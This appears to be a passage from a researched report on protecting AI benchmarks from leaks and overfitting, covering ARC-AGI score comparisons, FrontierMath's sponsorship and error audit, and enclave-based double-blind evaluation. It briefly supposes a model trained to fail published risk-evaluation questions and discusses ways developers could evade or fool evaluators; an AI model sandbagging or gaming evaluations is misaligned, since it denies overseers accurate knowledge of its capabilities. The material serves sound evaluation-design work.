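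ARC Prize tried to match the difficulty of the sets rather than drawing them at random. For an honest system to pass 95% of the time, the standard error of the difference would have to be about 1.5 points. That requires a correlation of about 0.94 between results on the two sets, as if almost every public task were paired with a hidden task that the system solved or failed along with it. Testing the tasks on people can't establish such a close match, because two puzzles that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model.

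The limit is more realistic for high scores, which vary less. At a score of 95%, the standard error would be only 2.8 points even with two random sets of 120 tasks, and an honest system would pass about 70% of the time.

ARC-AGI-3 has fewer tasks, so its scores are noisier. With 25 public and 55 semi-private games, the standard error of the difference between the two scores can reach 12 points for a system that scores 50%. A 15-point limit allows for most of that noise, but a developer that cheated by obtaining the solutions to eight of the semi-private games could raise its system's score by up to 14.5 points and still pass.

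The comparison also requires that the same system produce both scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks. ARC Prize had verified a score of only 54% on hidden tasks. Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the first score and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the second, so the 21-point difference is not evidence of overfitting.

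A model trained to fail the published questions of a risk evaluation would score lower on them than on the hidden ones. ARC Prize's rule would also detect this, because the rule limits the difference between the two scores, whichever is higher.

### What a narrowing gap can mean

For commercial models, ARC Prize sets no limit on the gap between public and semi-private scores but tracks how it changes over time. Developers can train on the public tasks, which tends to raise public scores above semi-private ones. If the semi-private scores catch up, the hidden tasks may have leaked.

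Comparing public and hidden scores to detect a leak works best on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, so a model that hasn't seen the hidden tasks should score clearly higher on the public ones. The comparison fails once scores approach the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the leading models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher, whether or not anything has leaked. On ARC-AGI-2, the two sets are so similar that there is little gap even without a leak. On ARC-AGI-3, if the current policy is right that the semi-private games are easier, a leak would widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

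A small gap can also mean that a developer has fitted its model equally to both sets. Xu and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

### How a model can prepare for hidden tasks it has never seen

A developer can prepare for hidden tasks without seeing them if the public ones are similar enough. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how this could work. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that many of the hidden ones closely resemble something in the training data, which leaves the model much less to work out during the test.

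Competitors have openly trained on invented puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, relied heavily on them. Such training should raise public and semi-private scores together, so ARC Prize's comparison would not detect it. Matching the two sets more closely makes the comparison more precise, but it also lets competitors learn more about the hidden tasks from the public ones.

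Chollet and colleagues believe that commercial models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of numbers, while people see it in colour, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The instructions to Gemini did not mention ARC-AGI or the colours, but its written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". It had evidently learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the numbers alone.

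This is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained ARC-AGI material, but all of that material could have been public. It does not show that Gemini was trained on a hidden task, or that information about the colours helped it solve one. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it raised scores. An evaluator could roughly estimate that effect by presenting the hidden tasks in an unfamiliar format, such as letters in place of numbers, and measuring how far scores fell.

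### How ARC-AGI-3 makes preparation harder

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 so that the public games would reveal less about the hidden ones. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for each public one. The hidden games also use a wider range of rules and overlap little with the public games. The designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

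The scoring rewards models that learn a game quickly. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the model takes 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count more toward the game's score.

ARC Prize does not list scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games on its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

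ARC Prize also tested how well preparation for a few games carries over to others. Researchers who had seen only three of the public games built harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game and can give it strategies or tools. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, so the example suggests that some gains carry over to unfamiliar games, although ARC Prize concludes that they do not.

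### How quickly models mastered ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

Part of the increase comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize now also reports scores from a "provider adapter", a harness that uses each company's own memory features. The table's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and those for the other two models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

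| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. A risk evaluator who used only the basic tools could badly underestimate a model, as with GPT-4 Turbo and the software flaws.

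Even the standard scores are far above those at launch, and ARC Prize regards them as real progress. Leaked tasks are probably not the main reason for the increase. According to Faisal, the best competition entries scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 72.56% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which no commercial provider had received. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached similar scores on the competition's public leaderboards with an open model, limited hardware and no internet access. But entrants built these systems specifically for ARC-AGI, so their results do not rule out that companies also trained on lookalike games.

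ARC Prize's other defence against leaks and overfitting is to release a new version of the test about once a year. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after that, so a yearly schedule can leave more than half a year in which the test barely distinguishes the best models. Replacement is also expensive. ARC Prize paid about 500 people to try the ARC-AGI-3 games before launch, at $115 per session plus $5 for each game completed, for a total of more than $50,000 even if each person attended only once.

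ARC Prize is retiring ARC-AGI-2 from official competitions after 2026, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly to track progress, because 50% on one does not represent the same ability as 50% on the next. A risk evaluator that replaced its test this way would have to decide again which scores count as dangerous.

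## Who owned FrontierMath's secret questions and who found their errors

ARC Prize gives its sponsors no access to its hidden tasks, but OpenAI owned most of the secret questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare AI models. Although FrontierMath does not test for danger, it is the best-documented case of what can go wrong inside a private test set. Epoch has published the terms of OpenAI's access and reported that it later found faults in 147 of the 350 problems.

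### How OpenAI came to own the questions

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it, and a typical problem takes an expert hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a program can check them and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. The problems were new and unpublished, and no model solved more than 2% of them.

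On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath's problems. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI was involved. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use the problems.

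Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before announcing FrontierMath in November but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement. Epoch was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it admits that many did not know.

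Besiroglu told critics that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps such a promise, and even one that does can over-fit by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025 Epoch reported that o3 had scored about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* recounts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing power, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch used. The lower score is also weak evidence against memorisation, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of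 those 290 problems. But it did not confirm the 25.2% that OpenAI had advertised.

### What a developer can do without the solutions

Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems out of the 300. At first, Besiroglu said that Epoch had withheld a separate set from OpenAI, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing one. The January statement clarified that the set was unfinished and that OpenAI would receive its questions.

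In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this holdout an illusion. He argued that if Epoch can pay mathematicians to solve a problem, OpenAI can pay others to solve it too, while rival companies would first see the questions during the test. Romer also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. He said a company racing to dominate a market may need people to believe a false claim for only a short time.

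A holdout of questions protects against more than a holdout of solutions does:

| What a developer might do | Only solutions withheld | Questions withheld too |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the official solutions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Pay experts to solve the questions and train on their work | Possible | Impossible until the questions reach its servers |
| Train on invented problems that resemble the questions | Possible, with the exact questions as a guide | Possible, with only other problems as a guide |
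| Mark each new version against the official answers | Impossible | Impossible |

The cost of commissioning its own solutions would not deter a large company. Contributors received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, so 50 solutions would cost $15,000 to $50,000 at the same rates. Withholding the official solutions still helps somewhat, because a company that has them could train on them by accident, whereas one that commissions its own has to decide to cheat and involve other people.

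### What the scores on withheld problems show

Choosing the 50 withheld problems at random makes them a fair comparison with the other 240 or so private ones. For a model that solves half of each set, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so an unfair advantage would have to exceed roughly 15 points to be detectable. If a developer had someone solve the withheld problems too, there might be no gap.

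FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a later set of 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI has 28 of the private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 OpenAI has (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld (50%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting".

That is correct, but the result is odd. If the two groups were equally difficult, there would be only about a 2% chance that at least 10 of the 15 solved problems came from the 20 held out. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier or less faulty, in which case a model with no unfair advantage should do better on them. That difference could hide a moderate unfair advantage on OpenAI's 28 problems. Epoch could check by comparing the gap between the two groups' scores for OpenAI's models with the gap for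 Anthropic's and Google's models, whose developers have neither group. If OpenAI's models did better on the 28, relative to the 20, than the other models did, the difference in difficulty could not explain it.

### How Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI had experts review every problem before the launch, then gave a random subsample a second review, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch gave its original estimate of the error rate as 7%, said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious.

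This assumption affected Epoch's conclusions about AI. Across all the runs Epoch had collected by October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch guessed that repeating the runs would bring the total to at most 70%. It set aside 10% of the problems as faulty and concluded that models at the time probably couldn't solve the remaining 20%.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these totals:

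| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

With an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3, many of the problems that looked too hard in October may simply have been broken.

Epoch calls the errors "small but critical" and has described the method only in outline. In earlier work, it mentions three kinds of error: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in the program that checks answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses almost the same categories and gives an example of the third, a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

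Epoch had already found two such errors while testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January. In one Tier 4 problem, a grading error had denied five OpenAI models credit for correct answers. Epoch had kept the answers, so it could regrade them. In the other problem, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch had to correct it and rerun the stronger models, two of which solved the new version.

### How the errors distorted scores

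Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version are "higher across the board", while the ranking of models is similar. The new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from 35.4% to 72.5% after the corrections. The article attributes most of this rise to the corrections, which is barely possible. The original score is 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem, removing seven of them would leave it with 17 out of 41, and solving all 12 of the corrected ones would bring it to 29 out of 41, or 71%. Even this best case is slightly below the reported score, so some of the rise probably came from different settings or chance variation between runs.

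Because the rankings were similar, the errors matter little for deciding which model is best at mathematics. But they were serious for risk evaluation, which depends on a model's absolute capability. If 50% on Tier 4 had been the threshold for calling a model dangerous, GPT-5.5 would have been judged safe on the faulty version and dangerous on the corrected one. Wrong answer keys usually make models look less capable than they are, because a capable model loses marks for correct answers.

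### How many questions an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor can check the quality of a secret test without reading all of it. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. An auditor who checked ten random FrontierMath problems would therefore almost certainly have found a faulty one.

Showing that a test is good takes a larger sample. If 5% of the problems were faulty, the chance of an auditor finding no errors in 59 problems would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For a test of only 350 problems, a sample of 53 is enough. One faulty problem among the 59 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 8%. The owner must fix the full set of problems beforehand, and the auditor must choose the sample, because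 the owner could pick out its best problems.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error. Epoch's second reviewers found errors in about 5% of a random subsample, and the 2026 audit found them in 42% of the full set. If the early problems were as faulty as the later ones, and both reviews counted errors in the same way, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. A clean sample means much less when the auditor misses errors:

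| Share of errors the auditor recognises | Limit on the error rate after 59 apparently sound problems | Apparently sound problems needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 59 |
| Half | 10% | 119 |
| One in eight | 40% | 478 |

If reviewers like those of 2024 had checked 59 problems and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been close to the one Epoch eventually found. Even if they had read all 350, that would not have been enough to show that the rate was at most 5%. An owner can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by slipping in some problems with known errors and counting how many they flag.

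Statistics can also direct reviewers to the most suspicious questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses a table of which models got which questions right to pick out 50 questions for experts to check. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on any single question too, so a question that breaks this pattern may be faulty. The method needs only the table, which an owner could give to outsiders without revealing the questions. It cannot help with questions that every model fails, which matter most in a test at the limit of what models can do, because the table looks the same whether a question is very hard or has a wrong answer key.

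### Whether publication would have exposed the errors sooner

Publishing the problems would have let far more people check them for errors. OpenAI's ownership kept the problems from rival developers, who had good reason to dispute incorrect grading. OpenAI had the same incentive and held most of the solutions, but the errors remained until Epoch's audit.

Faulty questions can also survive in public, as they did in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Epoch published 12 of the FrontierMath problems, and one of them, in a set dated February 2025, contained a mistake that Epoch did not fix until January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. If Epoch had chosen the 12 at random, we would expect about five to be faulty, enough for a reader with enough expertise to challenge the early estimate of 5%.

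Physics tests have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 failures on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them. That is 97% of the failures examined, not of all the questions. But average scores rose by 46 points after the experts removed bad questions and corrected the grading.

A closer comparison is a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in spring 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contributors could read one another's questions and the models' attempts at them, and that their discussions uncovered several errors, some of them major. An AI review then flagged 16 possible remaining problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. Later runs of the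 models exposed four more wrong reference answers. The contributors changed three of these to GPT-5.5 Pro's answer and one to something else.

Access and expertise both helped in Leipzig, but neither was enough without capable AI models. In November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a model's disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence of an error in the key, but by 2026 it was a good reason to check. Publishing the problems would therefore probably have exposed some errors earlier, though many might still have gone unnoticed until models improved. It would also have made every later score harder to trust, since developers could have trained on the problems.

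AI reviewers that concentrate on questions models fail will miss those where a model's answer matches an error in the answer key, and their corrections will tend to raise scores. The reviewing model also needs the secret questions and answers, so the owner must either send them to a developer's servers or run an open model, usually a less capable one, on its own machines. Sending them out may be unacceptable for a test of biological weapons knowledge.

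A newer Epoch AI benchmark asks models to prove 68 mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The questions are public, and there is no answer key to leak or get wrong, though Epoch warns that some of the Lean statements may contain errors. This approach cannot work for most risk evaluations, because no program can verify, for example, that a model's advice would help someone grow a virus.

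## How Google and outside evaluators hid a model and a test from each other

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize and Epoch AI send secret questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to misuse them. The developer could instead send its model to the evaluator, but few companies will hand over a copy of their most valuable product. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this the problem of mutual privacy, because each side wants to keep something secret from the other (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025). In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Google model on secret prompts without either side seeing the other's material.

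### How NIST tests face-recognition software

In an older solution, the company sends its product to a government laboratory that it trusts. Any vendor may submit software to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST runs all the software in the same computing environment and on the same images, which no vendor has seen. It often keeps the images secret even after a round of testing ends, according to Truong and colleagues.

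NIST publishes detailed reports on face recognition software with two main error rates. The false match rate is how often the software decides that two different people are the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two pictures of one person. NIST runs separate tests for comparing a face with a single photograph, searching for a face in a large collection, and recognising people in masks. It has also reported on demographic bias in the software.

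The public can't inspect the images, so it has to trust that NIST chose and labelled them well. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and researchers and the agencies that use its reports scrutinise its methods.

This arrangement is hard to copy for the leading AI models. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are most of what a thief would need to run it without the developer's permission or safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, and developers also guard the weights for reasons of national security. A laboratory would also need the developer's private software and enough specialised chips. Vendors have a reason to take part in NIST's tests because government agencies and the biometrics industry use the results widely, but AI developers mostly submit to outside testing voluntarily and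 can withdraw if they dislike the terms.

None of this applies to models with public weights, because an evaluator can download them. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unencrypted weights of a leading proprietary model so that the evaluator could keep its test secret.

### What each side wants to hide

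Bucknall and colleagues define mutual privacy with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these two sets overlap. The problem is mutual if P_E, the information the evaluator wants to keep private, also overlaps with R_M, the information the owner needs from the evaluator.

An evaluator may need to see inside the model, for example to study its internal calculations, but the developer doesn't need to read the questions for its model to answer them. The developer may still want to watch the evaluator's work to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits and handles sensitive material securely, but this could reveal the questions.

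Keeping the developer away from the test also has a drawback. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much the same help by giving evaluators better access and more information. The evaluators would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

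### How an enclave can protect both secrets

The pilot used a secure enclave, which runs on a chip with secret numbers burned in by its manufacturer. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that removed the memory from its own machine would find only scrambled data.

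Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running exactly that program before sending a balance.

An AI evaluation is harder because the two sides also have private code. Trask and colleagues propose the following procedure:

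1. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers. The operating system has no screen, keyboard or remote login through which someone could interfere.
2. The enclave measures its software. As each layer loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes, which is the attestation. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
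4. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. A hash identifies a file without revealing what the file does, so the software has to be public and its build reproducible. Anyone who compiles the source code then gets an identical file with the same hash, and a single person who gets a different one can expose a substitution.
5. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test, each with the code to run it. Each side reads the other's code, in which trade secrets may be blacked out. Software checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
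6. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The encryption may not slow the test much. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% extra computing for Nvidia's H100 chip, though the figure comes from Nvidia.

### What the evaluators tested in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial of the idea. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that manages the uploads and approvals. In 2024, it worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to run GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a public set of biology questions. Neither side had a real secret to protect, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. The trial still showed that two organisations could operate such a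 system together, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The 2026 pilot protected real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from a generation it had already replaced. The model ran in Google's cloud on one H100, with an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's main memory.

The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make audits of leading AI systems possible rather than conduct them itself, though it planned some pilot audits. Its prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate launched in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). An evaluator model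 assesses the responses, and the developers' models had no access to it or to the prompts in advance.

For the pilot, MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts concerned weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that set the grading criteria. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff grade the responses.

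Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own secret prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Neither the two evaluators' scores nor the number of prompts appears in the technical report by Trask and colleagues, in OpenMined's account or in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The technical report gives AILuminate's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Half of its 30 authors have a Google affiliation, and the others belong to organisations that took part, so no outsider has vouched for the pilot. The public learned that the method could work on a commercial model, but not how safe the model was.

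Even a published score would have depended on AVERI's grading. AVERI's staff graded the responses outside the enclave, so the attestation could cover how the model produced those responses but not whether the grades were right. Google couldn't dispute a grade because it saw neither the prompts nor the responses. An auditor acceptable to both sides could regrade a sample if AVERI had kept its records.

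The pilot also leaves open whether the method works for the largest models. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of chips.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of the proposed procedure in several ways, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

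| What had to be true | Why AVERI could not confirm it | Whom it had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's code did not leak the prompts | Some of the code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect it all | Google |
| The operating system matched its published source code | Each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it | Google and the outside party that validated its build process |
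| The attestation report was genuine | Google's services signed and verified it | Google |
| The processor's built-in software was sound | The source code is closed | Intel |
| The chips' secret keys had not leaked | Only the manufacturers control how they make and certify the keys | Intel and Nvidia |

The uninspected code is a serious gap, because attestation can show that a particular program ran but not that it is harmless. The check on blacked-out passages was meant to solve this by requiring the hidden code to use only approved open-source functions, but rewriting Gemini's software that way would have taken too much engineering for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

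How much the gap matters depends on whether the software around Google's code blocked every route out of the enclave. Google's program for running the model used a type of connection that links programs on the same machine. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would not by itself stop hidden code from opening another connection.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a design that depends less on reading the code. They run the model and the test's code in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, and release only one combined result. If that result is a whole-number percentage, it has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information, too little for hidden code to leak a test set or a model. The drawback is that nobody can read the model's responses afterwards to look for grading errors.

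Enclaves also have weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for instance through the time a calculation takes. They also mention attacks in which two memory addresses lead to the same data. Once someone discovers a weakness, users can refuse to send data to machines with the affected software, but this can't make a leaked test secret again.

### What the no-collusion assumption is worth when Google owns the cloud

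Trask and colleagues say the main assumption behind an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. This is plausible for an ordinary customer, because a cloud company would gain little from reading one customer's files and could lose many other customers if caught.

In the pilot, however, AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from Google, which owned the cloud. Google was one of the two parties that would have to collude, and it had a reason to want the prompts. The assumption therefore held only if no chip maker would help Google and Google could not break into chips it physically controlled.

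The chip makers' independence still provides some protection. Google does not have Intel's signing keys, and if Intel helped one cloud company read protected memory, it would endanger its business with all the others. Trask and colleagues add that the processor's closed software is identical for every user, so an operator can't alter it to target one evaluator.

Google's part in verification removes some of this protection. AVERI relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report, so Google could in principle have approved a false one alone. If AVERI had checked Intel's signature itself, Google would have needed Intel's help to forge a report. There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little to gain from doing so in a demonstration with no published scores. But a regulator could not rely on the same arrangement if Google's permission to release a model depended on the result.

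The pilot protected the prompts much better against accidents than against deliberate cheating. Under an ordinary agreement not to retain data, a misconfigured server could log the prompts, and an engineer might later add the logs to a training set without knowing what they contained. With an enclave, readable prompts never enter the company's normal logs, so someone at Google would have had to deliberately build a way around the protection to get them.

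An evaluator could reduce its dependence on Google by checking the chip makers' signatures directly or by using another company's cloud. If it used another cloud, Google would have to trust a competitor's machines with its encrypted weights. Enclaves are supposed to make this safe, so a developer's willingness to do it would be good evidence that the developer trusts the technology.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. An attacker who must compromise all three to fake the result has a 0.0001% chance of success, but the chance that at least one leaks the test or the model rises to about 3%.

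### How to check that the tested model is the one people use

Even a perfect attestation would describe only what ran inside the enclave, and the pilot provided no such evidence about the servers that run Gemini for Google's customers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may be tempted to submit one version for testing and sell another, because changes that improve a safety score can make a model less useful to customers. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model at least a week before release, but says it is hard to verify that the released model is nearly the same as the one submitted.

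Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This would prevent honest confusion, such as the mix-up over which Llama 4 model had received the Chatbot Arena score, but a dishonest developer could still give the same number to two different models.

*Attestable Audits* offers stronger evidence by also using an enclave to serve the model to customers. After the audit, the first enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score. The developer later serves the model from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the published record and does not run if they differ. Customers receive each answer with a signed statement showing that it came from the audited model.

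The prototype was expensive and slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics chip, and was about 110 times slower. A similar processor without an enclave cost $2.61, which is the cost that matches the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, and Nvidia's figure of less than 5% suggests that it could fall much further.

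Compression can weaken a model, so a test of a compressed copy may understate the danger of the full one. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while the less compressed version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%, partly because it could handle longer inputs. The design allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and then deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from it.

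An evaluator could run a simpler check by sending the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers. If one version refused 5% of requests and the other 10%, sending about 430 prompts to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This would catch a careless substitution, but a developer that recognised the prompts could still route them to the tested version. Filters around the public service might also change the answers even if the underlying model were the same.

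### What zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot hide

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and then prove that the model with that hash gave certain answers to a test. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker, as they would with an enclave.

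Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer much better than the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues found that two 2024 proposals for auditing models this way both assume the developer can see the entire audit, since it runs the model and produces the proof. They also knew of no cryptographic way to prove that a company was not logging the prompts sent to its servers. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to public tests, or to secret questions that the evaluator will never use again.

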